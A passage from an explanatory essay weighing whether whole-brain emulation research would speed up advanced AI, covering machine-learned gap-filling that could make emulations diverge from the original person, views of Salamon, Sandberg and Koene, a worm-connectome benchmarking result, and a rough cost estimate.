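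Machine learning could make it harder to trust that an emulation will behave like the original person. Recordings will probably remain too sparse to show how every part of a human brain works, so researchers may train artificial networks to fill the gaps. A trained network can perform well without working the way the brain does. The finished emulation might resemble a person for half a minute and then diverge as it learned in ways no human does. An army that selected the original person for loyalty would have little reason to trust the emulation.

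Salamon thought funding computational neuroscience was the most likely way to speed up emulation, but better neuroscience, scanning and computers would also speed up brain-like AI. She was least certain about whether anyone could make emulation arrive before advanced AI.

Sandberg was less worried about the spillover. Wiley reports that Sandberg and Randal Koene, who runs the Carboncopies Foundation, concluded that emulation research might not help AI very much, because researchers can copy the low-level behaviour of neurons without learning how it produces intelligence. For a similar reason, some critics of emulation research exempt mapping the brain's wiring from their criticism, since it doesn't require anyone to understand how the brain learns.

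A small experiment supports that exception. Nichele (2026), in *Benchmarking the Connectomes of Caenorhabditis elegans within the Reservoir Computing Framework*, used worm wiring diagrams as the fixed core of artificial networks and trained only the part that read their outputs. Networks of the same size with randomised wiring often did better than the worm-based ones on the test tasks. The result is weak evidence about human brains, whose wiring might have more useful features, but it suggests that a brain map doesn't automatically give AI developers a better design.

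The small scale of the research also limits the harm. One rough estimate is that spending $100 million on emulation before advanced AI arrives would make that AI arrive about a day sooner. A discovery about how brains learn could speed up AI much more than the average result would, so the estimate doesn't rule out a large effect. But if advanced AI is already close, rivals have far more to fear from each other's AI laboratories than from research on fly brains.
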